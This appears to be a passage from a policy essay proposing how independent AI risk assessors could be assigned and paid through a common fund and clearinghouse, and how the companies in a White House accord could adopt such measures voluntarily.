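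Assigning assessors and paying them from a common fund does well in this comparison because it uses existing assessors and changes only who chooses and pays them. It would work best if a sample of the assessments were re-checked, as in Gujarat. The company's main legitimate objection would be about protecting its secrets. Assessors could address much of this concern by working on company premises under the security rules that METR's staff already accept at Anthropic.

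Auditors specialise, which limits how random the draw can be. A clearinghouse can't send a biologist to assess deception, and only one or two teams may be qualified for some risks. If there are two, the clearinghouse could alternate between them, so each would know the other would soon see its work. If there is only one, the clearinghouse could still set the fee and the length of the contract, and receive the report at the same time as the company.

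The six companies in the White House accord could adopt these measures without waiting for Congress. They could let their independent directors draw an assessor from an agreed list, pay into a fund that none of them controls, and register the engagement before it starts. They could back out at any time, as they can with the rest of the accord, but they would have to do so publicly.
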